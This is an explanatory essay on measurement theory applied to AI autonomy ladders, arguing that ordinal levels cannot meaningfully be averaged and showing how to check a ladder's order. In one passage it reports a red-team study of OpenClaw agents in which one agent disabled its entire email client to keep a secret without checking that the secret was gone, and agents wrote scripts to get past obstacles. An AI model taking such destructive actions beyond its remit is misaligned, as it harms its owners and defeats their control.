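# Why ordinal levels of AI autonomy cannot meaningfully be added or averaged

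## Autonomy levels, types of scale and the test of meaningfulness

An autonomy ladder is a set of numbered levels that sorts AI systems by how independently they act. These ladders usually describe AI agents, which are programs built around an AI model that can take actions such as running code, searching the web or sending a message. A system at level 4 acts more independently than a system at level 3, but the numbers don't show how much more. Anyone who adds or averages them is assuming something about the distances between levels, usually without saying so, and different numbers in the same order can give a different result.

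In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) of the University of Washington define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They divide it into five levels according to the role that remains for the user, and illustrate each level with the same request, from a user who wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

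1. Operator. The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on demand. It suggests search queries, or summarises a report that the user has open.
2. Collaborator. User and agent plan together, divide the tasks and work side by side. The user might hand over the reading and keep the data analysis, and can edit the agent's work or take it over at any moment.
3. Consultant. The agent plans and carries out most of the work, and asks the user for expertise and preferences along the way. The user can request changes but may have no means of taking control directly.
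4. Approver. The agent turns to the user only when it meets an obstacle that it cannot clear alone, such as a missing password, or when a consequential action needs a sign-off.
5. Observer. The agent makes every decision. The user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all.

In June 2025 Feng and colleagues put Microsoft Copilot at level 1, OpenAI's Operator at level 2, Google's Gemini Deep Research at level 3, the coding agent Devin at level 4 and the research system The AI Scientist at level 5. The level reflects a design decision, not the agent's skill. A very capable agent is at a low level if it has to consult its user before every action, and a weak one can be at a high level if it does simple work unattended.

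Others have since adopted the ladder. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, classifies products from L1 to L5, and the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the same levels to sort a company's own agents into risk tiers, with stricter controls at higher levels. Autonomy ladders borrow from driving automation, where the SAE J3016 standard grades vehicles by numbered level. People who use these ladders then add the numbers into risk scores and average them across groups of systems.

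### Four types of scale

Whether that arithmetic makes sense depends on what the numbers record. In the 1930s, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years debating whether anyone could measure human sensation, and ended in disagreement. Its test case was a loudness scale developed by Stevens, a Harvard psychologist. His reply, *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946), became the standard account. It defines measurement, in the broadest sense, as assigning numerals to things according to rules. Different rules produce different kinds of scale, and the kind of scale determines which statistics one may properly compute.

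The statistician David Hand (1996) points out in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement* that a length can be recorded in inches or centimetres, and that both sets of numbers are equally legitimate. If a conclusion holds in inches but fails in centimetres, something must be wrong. One should therefore use only statistics whose conclusions stay the same when one legitimate set of numbers is replaced by another. Such a change, now called an admissible transformation, alters the numbers but keeps everything the scale records.

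| Scale | Everyday example | What the numbers record | Admissible transformations | Permitted statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Numbers on football shirts | Same or different | Any one-to-one exchange of numbers | Number of cases, mode, contingency correlation |
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | Greater or less | Any strictly increasing change | Median, percentiles |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit | Equal differences | x′ = ax + b, with a > 0 | Mean, standard deviation, correlation coefficients |
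| Ratio | Periods of time | Equal ratios | x′ = ax, with a > 0 | Coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) |

Each type of scale in the table also has the properties of the types above it. An interval scale, for example, also records order, so it permits the median as well as the mean. The numbers carry more information in each successive row, so fewer transformations preserve all of it and more statistics are permitted.

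Mineral hardness ranks are ordinal. A scratch test shows only which of two minerals is harder, so the ranks 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 300 represent the same results. Equal steps on a thermometer represent equal volumes of expansion, so a rise from 10 to 20 degrees matches a rise from 20 to 30. But zero is a convention in Celsius and Fahrenheit, so ratios of temperatures depend on the unit. The number 20 is twice 10, but 20°C and 10°C are 68°F and 50°F. Zero duration means no time at all, so if one duration is twice another, it is twice as long in every unit.

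The median belongs in the ordinal row because renumbering the levels does not change which case is in the middle, as long as the order stays the same. The mean depends on the distances between the numbers, so a case that is exactly at the mean under one numbering can be well away from it under another.

In the table, rank-order correlation, which compares two rankings of the same cases, appears under interval scales because Stevens held that it treats successive ranks as equally spaced. This is stricter than his own criterion requires. A strictly increasing change to the scale values keeps every rank the same, so it doesn't change the coefficient.

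The user-role ladder can be placed in the table with a check from the end of Stevens's paper, which is to change the numbers and see whether the scale still serves its purpose. Swapping 2 and 4 makes the scale fail, because a collaborator's agent would then rank above a consultant's. The numbers are therefore more than names, at least if the five roles form a true order, which needs a separate check. Squaring the numbers changes the levels to 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, but the scale still works. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, in which an outside body would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, and a cap of 9 on the squared scale would bind the same agents as a cap of 3 on the original. Because the ladder still serves its purpose after squaring, it is not an interval scale.

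The method for assigning the levels also suggests that they are only ordinal. Feng and colleagues sketch an "assisted evaluation" in which an agent first attempts a set of tasks without help and counts as level 5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. If it falls short, the user gives approvals, as at level 4, then advice, as at level 3, and so on down until the agent passes. The agent's level is the one at which it first passes. Stevens holds that an interval scale requires an operation for comparing the sizes of the steps between levels, and this procedure doesn't include one.

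Stevens did not forbid averages of ordinal data. He wrote that most of the scales psychologists used widely and effectively were ordinal, and that, strictly speaking, means and standard deviations should not be used with them. Yet he granted the practice "a kind of pragmatic sanction" because it often led to fruitful results, and he thought that outlawing it would probably serve no good purpose. He insisted, however, that such means are wrong to the extent that the successive intervals are unequal. The error is small when the steps are nearly even, but the sizes of the steps between autonomy levels are unknown, so the size of the error is unknown as well. He was just as strict about interpolating a percentile between two levels, since that also assumes an even scale between them. Statisticians have argued over his rules ever since, as Hand recounts, but nobody disputes that the result of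 an average can depend on how the levels are numbered.

### Meaningful statements

Stevens classified statistics, but a reader judging a summary has to assess statements, such as that one group of agents is more autonomous than another or that autonomy rose over the winter. The philosopher Patrick Suppes supplied a test for such statements in 1959 and set it out again in a handbook chapter with Joseph Zinnes. That chapter, *Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963), calls a numerical statement meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays constant under admissible transformations of the scales it uses. The mathematician Fred Roberts studied the idea at length in a 1979 book. *Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers* (Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs, 2025) keeps the definition essentially unchanged and draws the consequence that comparing arithmetic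 means on an ordinal scale is meaningless, while comparing medians is meaningful.

Two statements about temperature illustrate the definition. The first is that today's maximum was 1.10 times yesterday's. If the maximums were 110 and 100 degrees Fahrenheit, the statement is true in Fahrenheit but false in Celsius, where they are 43.3 and 37.8 and the ratio is 1.15. The second is that the change from yesterday to today was 0.95 times the change from today to tomorrow. Suppes and Zinnes use readings of 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit, which give 19 divided by 20, or 0.95. The ratio is also 0.95 in Celsius. On these scales, it is therefore meaningful to state the ratio of two temperature differences but not the ratio of two temperatures.

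"Meaningless" is a technical word here. A statement is meaningless if it is true under some numbers and false under others that record the same facts, so that its truth depends on an arbitrary choice. Such a statement may be perfectly intelligible, and true under the numbers that somebody happens to use. A false statement, meanwhile, can be meaningful. "A mouse weighs more than an elephant" is false in grams, pounds and tonnes alike, and *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021), a paper on how to score search engines, gives it as an example of a meaningful statement. Roberts and colleagues cite the psychologist Joel Michell, who complained that the word "meaningless" encourages people to disregard statements that sometimes deserve attention.

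### The test, with two fleets of agents

The definition turns into a procedure with four steps.

1. Write the statement out in full, including the calculation. "Fleet A is more autonomous than fleet B" is too vague to test. "The mean level of fleet A exceeds the mean level of fleet B" will do.
2. Name the type of scale, going by what the method of assigning the numbers can detect.
3. Apply admissible transformations. For an ordinal ladder this means recoding: replace the level numbers by any others in the same order.
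4. See whether the truth value can change.

A single admissible transformation that changes a statement's truth value proves the statement meaningless. Proving a statement meaningful requires an argument that covers every admissible transformation, so a few successful trials are not enough. For means on an interval scale, replacing every x by ax + b, with a > 0, changes each group's mean from m to am + b. The inequality am₁ + b > am₂ + b holds exactly when m₁ > m₂, because b cancels and a is positive. A comparison of two mean temperatures is therefore meaningful. This argument does not work for ordinal scales, because their admissible transformations need only preserve order and may not have the form ax + b.

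Suppose fleet A has three agents at levels 2, 2 and 5, and fleet B has three at levels 2, 3 and 3. The first row below uses the published numbers, and the second recodes levels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8.

| Numbers for the five levels | Fleet A | Fleet B | Mean of A | Mean of B | Median of A | Median of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 2, 5 | 2, 3, 3 | 3 | 2.67 | 2 | 3 |
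| 1, 2, 6, 7, 8 | 2, 2, 8 | 2, 6, 6 | 4 | 4.67 | 2 | 6 |

Fleet A has the higher mean with the published numbers, but fleet B has the higher mean after the recoding. The recoding changes neither the agents' behaviour nor their order, so the statement that A has the higher mean fails the test. Fleet B has the higher median both times, and would under any order-preserving recoding, because its middle agent is at level 3 and fleet A's is at level 2.

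A little algebra shows where the reversal comes from. Write f(2), f(3) and f(5) for whatever numbers the levels receive. Fleet A has the higher mean when 2f(2) + f(5) is greater than f(2) + 2f(3), which rearranges to

f(5) − f(3) > f(3) − f(2).

The comparison of the fleets depends on whether moving the user from consultant to observer adds more autonomy than moving the user from collaborator to consultant. With the published numbers, the first move adds 2 and the second adds 1, merely because the first goes up two levels and the second goes up one. The recoding reverses the order, since the first move then adds 2 and the second adds 4.

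People could reasonably disagree about which step on the ladder is largest. Someone who cares most about the user's power to take over the work directly could choose the step from 2 to 3, because the user may lose that power at level 3. Someone else could point out that at level 5 the user loses every form of input except the off-switch. The ladder records only the order of the roles, so it cannot settle this disagreement. Suppes and Zinnes describe a kind of scale that would settle it, which they call hyperordinal. It records which of two differences is larger, but not the size of either. On a hyperordinal autonomy ladder, the comparison of fleet A with fleet B would be meaningful, although the ladder would still be weaker than an interval scale.

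Reversals of this sort are easy to construct. Roberts (2009), in *Measurement of Pollution*, has experts rate the loudness of machines from 1 (quiet) to 5 (extremely loud). Ratings of 5, 3 and 1 average 3, and ratings of 4, 4 and 2 average 3.33. Recoding ratings 1 to 5 as 30, 40, 65, 75 and 100 changes the averages to 65 and 63.33, so the first group now has the higher average. Fisher (2004), in *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again*, retells a similar case in which three ratings of 4 average more than ratings of 5, 4 and 1 (4 against 3.33), until recoding changes the averages to 100 and 101. He notes that the two groups differ greatly in spread, and that the original order would more likely survive if they did not. The two fleets also differ in spread, since fleet A has one agent far above the others and fleet B's agents are close together.

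Some statements about the mean of ordinal levels do pass the test of meaningfulness. Suppes and Zinnes stress that whether an operation is admissible depends on the whole statement containing it. A fleet at levels 4, 4 and 5 has a higher mean than a fleet at levels 1, 1 and 2 under every order-preserving recoding, because every agent in the first fleet outranks every agent in the second. In general, though, a higher mean does not justify the conclusion that a fleet has more autonomy.

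Published averages need the same scrutiny. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude rate the autonomy of nearly a million tool calls, which are single actions by agents, from 1 to 10. A low score meant that the agent appeared to be following explicit human instructions, and a high score meant that it appeared to be operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and took the mean of each group. Automated checks on the health of computer systems averaged 8.0, and autonomous cryptocurrency trades averaged 7.7. The description of the scale doesn't establish that the step from 3 to 4 equals the step from 8 to 9, so the averages alone cannot show that the health checks rank above the trades. The study also timed how long the coding agent Claude Code worked before it stopped. The 99.9th percentile nearly doubled in about three months, from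 under 25 minutes to over 45. This comparison is meaningful because minutes form a ratio scale, so the same near-doubling would appear in seconds. Anthropic does call working time an imperfect proxy for autonomy.

A change in an average over time, like a ranking, can depend on how the levels are numbered. Anthropic (2026), in its *Economic Index report* of March, found that users of Claude.ai gave the AI more autonomy in February than in the previous November. The news site PPC Land reports that the average rose from 3.38 to 3.41 on a scale from 1 to 5. The difference is statistically significant, so it is unlikely to be due to sampling alone, but even a significant difference can reverse when the levels are renumbered. For example, the average would rise by 0.03 if, in every hundred conversations, ten moved up from 1 to 2 and seven moved down from 5 to 4. If the step from 4 to 5 were twice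 as long as the others, the same movement would lower the average by 0.04. Checking whether anything like this happened requires the share of conversations at each level, which cannot be recovered from the two averages.

### The objection that the standard fixes the numbers

A reader may object that the recoding is artificial, because nobody numbers the levels 1, 2, 6, 7, 8. Feng and colleagues published the numbers 1 to 5 and others adopted them, so fleet A has a mean of 3 and fleet B a mean of 2.67.

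The published standard defines the labels, so two people who both write "level 4" mean the same role. That is useful, but the standard does not fix the distances between levels. Replacing the numerals with the letters A to E would leave every definition of a role unchanged. *Ordinal Variables*, from Common Mistakes in Using Statistics, gives the similar example of a survey that codes schooling from 1 for elementary school to 5 for a graduate degree. Consecutive codes differ by one, but the amounts of education between them are uneven.

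Suppes and Zinnes answered this objection for temperature. With the words "in degrees Fahrenheit" added, the claim that today was 1.10 times as hot as yesterday is plainly true or false, but it then describes the weather relative to "a completely arbitrary choice of units". If the choice were not arbitrary, they argue, some meteorological experiment could distinguish the Fahrenheit scale from the centigrade one, and the idea of such an experiment is absurd. The equivalent for the ladder would be an experiment on agents that showed the observer role is a 5 and not an 8. Nothing in the definitions of the five roles indicates how to run that experiment.

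Standards also disagree with one another. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, compares the user-role ladder with an earlier one that Morris and colleagues based on the role of the AI. Collaboration between human and AI is level 3 on the earlier ladder and level 2 on the user-role ladder, though both end with a fully autonomous agent at level 5. Much the same working arrangement is therefore two steps below the top on one ladder and three steps below it on the other, so anyone who treats the numerals as distances has to explain which ladder is right.

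A defender of the average can still argue that the five levels are equally spaced. Roberts replies that the scale is then not ordinal, so the example does not apply. This position is coherent, and equal spacing would make the means of the two fleets comparable. But the position is also a claim about agents, namely that the change from operator to collaborator is as large as the change from approver to observer, and numbering the levels 1 to 5 is no evidence for that claim.

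## Checking that a ladder is ordered at all

Any set of numbered levels looks like an ordinal scale because the numbers are in order, but the systems assigned to them may not be ordered by autonomy. If they aren't, the median is no more useful than the mean, so the order needs checking before anyone chooses a summary statistic.

### What an order requires

Numbers can represent an order of autonomy only if "more autonomous than" behaves like "greater than" does for numbers. The relation must be asymmetric, so if system A is more autonomous than system B, then B is not more autonomous than A. It must also be transitive, so if A is more autonomous than B, and B is more autonomous than C, then A is more autonomous than C. Finally, any two systems must be comparable, meaning that one is more autonomous than the other or they are equally autonomous.

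A ladder is automatically ordered when each level has more of one attribute, such as minutes of unattended work, than the level below. It is also ordered when several attributes always rise together. The order can fail when attributes vary separately, for example if a reviewer rates three agents on three attributes and calls one agent more autonomous than another when it is ahead on at least two.

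| Agent | Range of actions | Time unattended | Range of conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low | High | Middle |
| B | High | Middle | Low |
| C | Middle | Low | High |

A is ahead of B on time and conditions, B is ahead of C on actions and time, and C is ahead of A on actions and conditions. The reviewer's rule is sensible, but it ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A, and no three numbers can be ordered that way.

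An ordering also requires that any two agents can be compared, and this condition fails more easily. Suppose one agent may run any code but must stop for approval after each step, while another can only search the web but works all night alone. Neither is clearly more autonomous, but that does not make them equal. Consider a third agent that is like the code-runner except that it can also spend money. It is clearly more autonomous than the code-runner, yet just as hard to compare with the searcher. If both were tied with the searcher, they would be tied with each other, and they are not. A ladder cannot represent agents that can't be ranked against each other, because it must put them on the same level or place one above the other.

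### How to check

The check has three steps.

1. List the attributes in each level's definition, and note which one separates each level from the level below. If the attribute changes on the way up, be suspicious.
2. Look for a crossing pair, meaning two systems that are each higher than the other on some attribute. A system that someone could easily build will do, since the ladder has to classify future systems too.
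3. Have several people place the same systems independently, and see where they disagree.

The user-role ladder of Feng and colleagues is ordered, because the user's share of the decisions shrinks at every level. Other ladders are less clearly ordered. *Defining AI Agents*, for example, reproduces a five-level hierarchy of agent capabilities whose levels are tool use, planning, adaptability, groundedness (keeping to the facts of the current situation) and common-sense reasoning. These are different abilities, and they form an order only if no agent ever passes a higher level while failing a lower one. Finding that out would require testing agents.

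Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, provide an example for the second and third steps. They read the source code of ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for AI agents. Three researchers scored each application as lower, middle or higher in autonomy on five attributes: the actions it can take, the environment it runs in, how tightly the developer fixes the interactions between its agents, how often it consults the user, and how easily people can monitor it. GPT-Academic scored higher than AutoTx on actions, environment and interactions, but it always consults its user and AutoTx never does, so neither application is more autonomous on every attribute. Combining the five scores into one ladder would require deciding which application ranks higher, a problem Cihon and colleagues avoid by keeping the scores separate.

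The raters' agreement was 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. By attribute, it was 0.67 for interactions, 0.65 for consulting the user, 0.60 for environment, 0.47 for monitoring and 0.30 for actions. Cihon and colleagues attribute the low figure for actions to the custom tools and extra frameworks that developers add, which complicate the review. Difficulty in reading code doesn't show that actions lack an order. High agreement would not prove an order either, since people can agree perfectly about the numbers on football shirts, which don't rank the players. Fleiss' kappa in its usual form also treats a split between lower and higher as no worse than a split between lower and middle. A better, more direct test of order is to show raters two systems at a time, ask which is more autonomous, and look for circular rankings and for pairs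 on which the raters disagree.

Cihon and colleagues raise one such pair themselves. One agent needs approval after each mouse click, and the other needs it only after trying several tools for finding information. They leave open which is more autonomous and say the answer might depend on what kinds of action require approval.

### Acting freely and knowing when to stop

*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) extends the levels of vehicle automation to artificial agents in general. The last column below applies the first step of the check.

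| Level | Definition | Example | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Carries out a hard-coded task | Factory arm that goes through its motions even if the part is missing | |
| L1 | Supports a human's actions | Grammar checker that suggests corrections | Offers help |
| L2 | Acts alone on well-defined sub-tasks | Robot vacuum that needs help with new obstacles | Acts without approval |
| L3 | Acts alone in some conditions and decides when to hand back control | Surgical robot that sutures, and calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding | Monitors its own limits |
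| L4 | Acts alone continuously, but a human can override it | Warehouse robot in a fenced facility | Works without handing back |
| L5 | Acts alone in all conditions | Digital agronomist that runs a farm's planting and harvest | Has no constraints or oversight |

Up to L2, the levels track how much the agent does by itself. L3 adds a different criterion, the ability to recognise when a situation calls for a human. This ability conflicts with the user-role ladder, where an agent that turns to its user ranks below one that never does.

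*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) shows the consequences when it uses Mirsky's levels to describe six agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to tools and messaging, and twenty researchers probed and attacked them for two weeks. The agents had email accounts, persistent memory and unrestricted command-line access to their own virtual machines, some with administrator rights, and they could rewrite their own operating instructions. One agent disabled its entire email client to keep a secret, without properly checking that the secret was gone.

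Shapira and colleagues place these agents at L2, the same level as a robot vacuum, though they acknowledge that the agents run commands, send email and manage files on their own. The agents could not reliably tell when a task exceeded their competence or when to defer to their owners. L3 requires this ability, and an agent that only gets stuck and waits for help does not meet the requirement.

Mirsky's surgical robot is at L3 because it does one narrow job and can recognize when to call the surgeon. The OpenClaw agents are at L2, even though they can do almost anything a computer allows. They have more latitude to act than the robot but are worse at monitoring themselves, so neither system ranks higher on both dimensions.

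On a ladder that tracks only latitude, the OpenClaw agents would be near or at the top. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grades systems on five levels by how far the model, instead of a human, controls what the program does. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on the program's flow. At the next three, the model chooses between paths, then also how to call a tool, then also whether to continue. At the highest, it creates and executes new code. The agents sometimes did this when they wrote small scripts to get past obstacles.

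Shapira and colleagues report evidence that supports L2 better than their own argument does, but it concerns initiative, which is yet another attribute. The agents seldom used the scheduling features that would have let them work unprompted. Humans initiated most actions, and the agents tended to ask for detailed instructions even when told to act autonomously. So the agents were not very independent in practice, whatever their access.

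One can also defend the placement by treating the levels as gates, so that a system's level is the last one it reaches before failing a requirement. This does order systems, but by the number of requirements they have met. L2 then means only that the system failed the requirement for L3, which is a poor guide to how closely to supervise it. For example, an agent that can run any command but cannot recognize when a task is beyond its abilities needs more supervision than a vacuum cleaner.

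Latitude and self-monitoring do not form a single order, because an owner can widen an agent's latitude in minutes by granting it access, without making the agent any better at judging its own limits.

### What an agent can do and what it may do

What a system can do and what it is allowed to do can also differ. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework from ExxonMobil that gives each system two levels. The capability level runs from C1, for a model that returns results when called, to C5, for a system that could run an entire operation. The allowed autonomy level runs from A1, where humans stay hands-on, to A5, where they only set policies. The allowed level cannot exceed the capability level, so a C3 system can have at most A3, but the company may choose any lower level.

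Two deployed systems illustrate the framework. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is C4 because it can plan and complete the whole job from a general goal. The company holds it at A3, with human supervision, because an unchecked repair job could corrupt other data. The other system helps engineers interpret about 20,000 field reports a year. It is C3 but is held at A2, where it may only advise, because mistakes with equipment in a well are largely irreversible.

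As deployed, the data system is higher in both capability and permission, so the two systems are easy to rank. But Zheng and colleagues also consider A2 a viable setting for the data system, and they expect that some of the advisory system's workflows may advance to A3. If both happened, the data system would be at C4 and A2, and those workflows would be at C3 and A3. On a single ladder that mixed capability with permission, reviewers could rank the data system higher because it can do more or lower because it is allowed to do less, and either ranking would be a correct reading of the ladder.

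Separating the two does not guarantee that each half is in order. At A1, agents do small tasks when a human calls on them. At A2, they give advice and humans do everything else, and at A3 agents act again, on longer workflows. Permission to act therefore falls from A1 to A2 before it rises. The levels could still be ordered by the scope of the agent's work, which grows from single tasks to decision support to workflows, but then scope should be the stated attribute. From A3 upwards the order is clear, because human control decreases from supervising each step, to setting goals in advance, to setting policy.

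### The driving standard

SAE International explicitly denies that its levels of driving automation, the best-known autonomy ladder, are ordinal. One heading in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an edition of the J3016 standard, reads "Level Assignments are Nominal, Rather than Ordinal, and are Never Fractional". The levels run from 0 to 5, but a higher level does not imply a better system, more sophisticated technology or a later stage of deployment. SAE International also rules out fractional levels such as 2.5 or 4.7, because they would blur the division of roles between driver and machine.

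The reasons given for the heading don't fully support it. The levels describe who does the driving, rather than merit, sophistication or date of deployment, and in that respect they ascend. At Level 1 the system handles steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both. At Level 3 it also watches the road and responds to it. At Level 4 it no longer needs a human to step in when something fails. SAE International itself writes of a "step-wise progression through the levels". Levels 0 to 4 are therefore ordinal as a record of how much of the driving the system takes over, but nominal as a record of quality.

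This order breaks down once conditions of use are taken into account. Every driving feature has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it is designed for. SAE International treats this as a separate axis from the division of roles, but combines the two into one set of levels for simplicity. Level 5 differs from Level 4 only in having no such limits. An airport shuttle on an enclosed track counts as Level 4, and such shuttles have existed for decades. A Level 3 car that copes with mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads is much harder to build. The shuttle does more of the driving, but the car drives in more conditions, so neither ranks higher on both axes. SAE International therefore says that accurately describing a feature from Level 1 to Level 4 requires both its level and its operational design domain.

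A test cannot settle a dispute over a driving feature's level, because the manufacturer assigns the level according to what the feature is designed to do. A Level 4 prototype stays at Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it. One car may have features at several levels, so the phrase "a Level 3 car" is imprecise.

Critics mostly object that the numbers are misleading. The Autopian, a car site, calls the system flawed because it looks like a ranking from less to more advanced but describes how the human and car share the driving. The Next Web's *SAE's vehicle automation classification system is bunk* makes a similar complaint and adds that labels such as "L2+", which no central source defines, encourage people to see a continuous spectrum. Social researchers who spent three years interviewing developers of self-driving cars raise a deeper objection in Technology and Society. They argue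 that the levels equate progress with more autonomy, when the public needs to know in which circumstances the technology would be useful.

The September 2026 edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* partly addresses these complaints. It keeps the six levels but replaces short names such as "partial", "high" and "full", which sounded like degrees of one thing. Level 4 is now described as automated driving under defined conditions, with no need for a human to drive to mitigate risk. This description covers both axes, but the level is still a single number.

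### The same number on different ladders

If a ladder passes the check, the order applies only to its own levels. Cihon and colleagues set five ladders side by side, and middle levels with the same number have little in common.

| Ladder | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | System steers and controls speed | System drives, with a human as fallback | System is its own fallback |
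| Medical robots | Human keeps discrete control | Human selects the plan and oversees it | System decides under human oversight |
| Human oversight of AI | Human approves the action | AI acts if the human does not veto | AI acts, then informs the human |
| Choice of actions | Human specifies the action | AI chooses one action from those a human allows | AI chooses steps and actions from those a human allows |
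| Length of task | Several minutes | Up to a few hours | A day |

A coding agent that can finish a day's work but needs its user to approve every action is at level 4 by task length and level 2 by human oversight. If one survey rates three such agents by task length and another rates the same three by oversight, the medians are 4 and 2, and a table combining the surveys would show a large difference between identical groups.

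Comparing medians doesn't help here, because each ladder can be recoded independently. Multiplying the oversight levels by ten raises the oversight group's median from 2 to 20, above the other group's 4. Any comparison of numbers across two ladders fails the test of meaningfulness unless someone first establishes which levels correspond.

### What remains when a ladder fails

If levels have no order, they still form a nominal scale, so counts and the most common category are meaningful, but the median is not. An organization can report that nine of its twenty agents may act without approval and compare that share between two years.

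Often some of the order survives. One system can be ranked as more autonomous than another if it is at least as high on every attribute and higher on at least one. Pairs cross, and stay unranked, when each system is higher on some attribute. This gives a partial order, which is asymmetric and transitive but does not rank every pair. The ten AutoGen applications form 45 pairs. Under this rule, the published scores give a ranking for 18 of them, two have identical scores, and the other 25 cross. Leaving out the monitoring attribute, on which the raters agreed poorly, reduces the crossings to 11. With all five attributes, AutoGen Studio ranks above AutoTx, but five applications have none ranked above them, so the rule does not identify a single most autonomous application.

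If the order of only two neighbouring levels is in doubt, merging them loses a little detail but restores the order, as it would for A1 and A2 in the ExxonMobil framework. If the ladder mixes attributes throughout, it is better to give each attribute its own ladder and report a profile, which lists a system's level on each one. For the OpenClaw agents, the profile would show wide latitude and poor self-monitoring instead of a single L2.

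## Summarising many systems on one ladder

Once a ladder has passed the check for order, an organisation can use it to describe many systems. Suppose a company runs 100 AI systems in each of two years and rates them all on Feng and colleagues' user-role ladder. The ladder goes from level 1, where the user is an operator, to level 5, where the user only observes.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
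|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Year two | 20% | 30% | 25% | 15% | 10% |

The next table lists statements the company might put in its annual report. The order of the levels supports a statement if renumbering them in the same order never changes whether the statement is true.

| Statement | Does the order support it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| System A (level 4) is at a higher level than system B (level 2) | Yes | Recoding keeps the order |
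| In year two, 25% of systems are at level 4 or above | Yes | The cut-off changes its number along with the systems |
| The share at level 1 fell from 40% to 20% | Yes | Recoding moves no system to another level |
| The median in year one is level 2 | Yes | The systems in the middle stay in the middle |
| The 80th percentile rose from level 3 to level 4 | Yes | It compares the levels of two systems |
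| The highest level rose from 4 to 5, and the lowest stayed at 1 | Yes | The top and bottom systems stay where they are |
| System A is twice as autonomous as system B | No | 4 is twice 2, but levels 2 and 4 could equally be numbered 2 and 7 |
| Going from level 1 to 2 adds as much autonomy as going from 4 to 5 | No | The ladder does not record the size of a step |
| The mean level in year two is 2.65 | No | The figure depends on the size of every step |
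| The standard deviation rose from 1.0 to 1.24 | No | It falls if the first step is ten times each of the others |
| Average autonomy rose by 0.65 levels | No | A level is not a unit of fixed size |
| Year two has a higher mean than year one | Yes, for these shares | Year two has a larger share at or above every level from 2 to 5 |

A report can say that a system went up one level, because this means only that the system moved to the next level on the ladder. But adding such moves together assumes that the steps are equal. If ten systems go up one level and five go down two, for example, the net change is zero only under that assumption.

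Percentiles can replace the standard deviation as a measure of spread. With the company's systems ranked from lowest to highest, the middle half, from the 26th to the 75th, were at levels 1 to 3 in year one and levels 2 to 3 in year two. This middle half became less spread out, although the standard deviation of the published numbers rose.

### The median of an even number of systems

With an odd number of systems, the median is the level of the middle system. A fleet of 100 has two middle systems, the 50th and 51st. In year one both are at level 2, so the median is 2. In year two the 50th is at level 2 and the 51st is at level 3, and the usual method is to average them and report 2.5.

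With an even number of systems, the median is usually calculated by averaging the two middle levels, so like any other mean it depends on how the levels are numbered. Suppose the two middle systems are both at level 3 in one fleet, and at levels 2 and 5 in another. The medians are 3 and 3.5, so the second fleet's is higher. If levels 1 to 5 are renumbered 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8, which keeps their order, the medians become 6 and 5, and the first fleet's is higher.

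The programming language Python averages the two middle values by default, but its documentation advises people with ordinal data to use the lower of the two (the low median) or the higher (the high median) instead. Reporting both is best when they differ. From year one to year two, the low median stayed at level 2 and the high median rose from level 2 to level 3. If the two medians move in opposite directions, the company shouldn't say that the median rose or fell.

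Python's *statistics* module also has a function for grouped data, which estimates where the median falls within a level. For year one it returns 1.83, because it treats the 30 systems at level 2 as if they were spread evenly from 1.5 to 2.5. Forty systems are below level 2, so the halfway mark of 50 falls a third of the way through that range. This interpolation is reasonable for ages or heights grouped into bands of equal width, but Stevens ruled it out for ordinal scales. Other percentiles need the same care, since much statistical software interpolates them by default.

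### What a mean assumes

A mean can be rewritten to show how it depends on the steps between levels. Let f(1) to f(5) be the numbers assigned to the five levels, and let d₂ = f(2) − f(1) be the step up to level 2. Define d₃, d₄ and d₅ in the same way. A system at level 3 then has the value f(1) + d₂ + d₃, because level 3 is two steps above level 1, and a system at level 5 has the value f(1) + d₂ + d₃ + d₄ + d₅.

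To find the mean, add up these values and divide by the number of systems. Every system contributes f(1). The step d₂ is included once for each system at level 2 or above, d₃ once for each system at level 3 or above, and so on. If P₂ is the share of systems at level 2 or above, and P₃, P₄ and P₅ are the shares at or above the higher levels, then

mean = f(1) + d₂P₂ + d₃P₃ + d₄P₄ + d₅P₅.

The mean equals the value of level 1 plus, for each higher level, the increase in value from the level below multiplied by the share of systems at or above that higher level. *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* (Kaiser and Vendrik, 2020) uses an equivalent formula, written with the shares at or below each level, to study average answers to questions about happiness.

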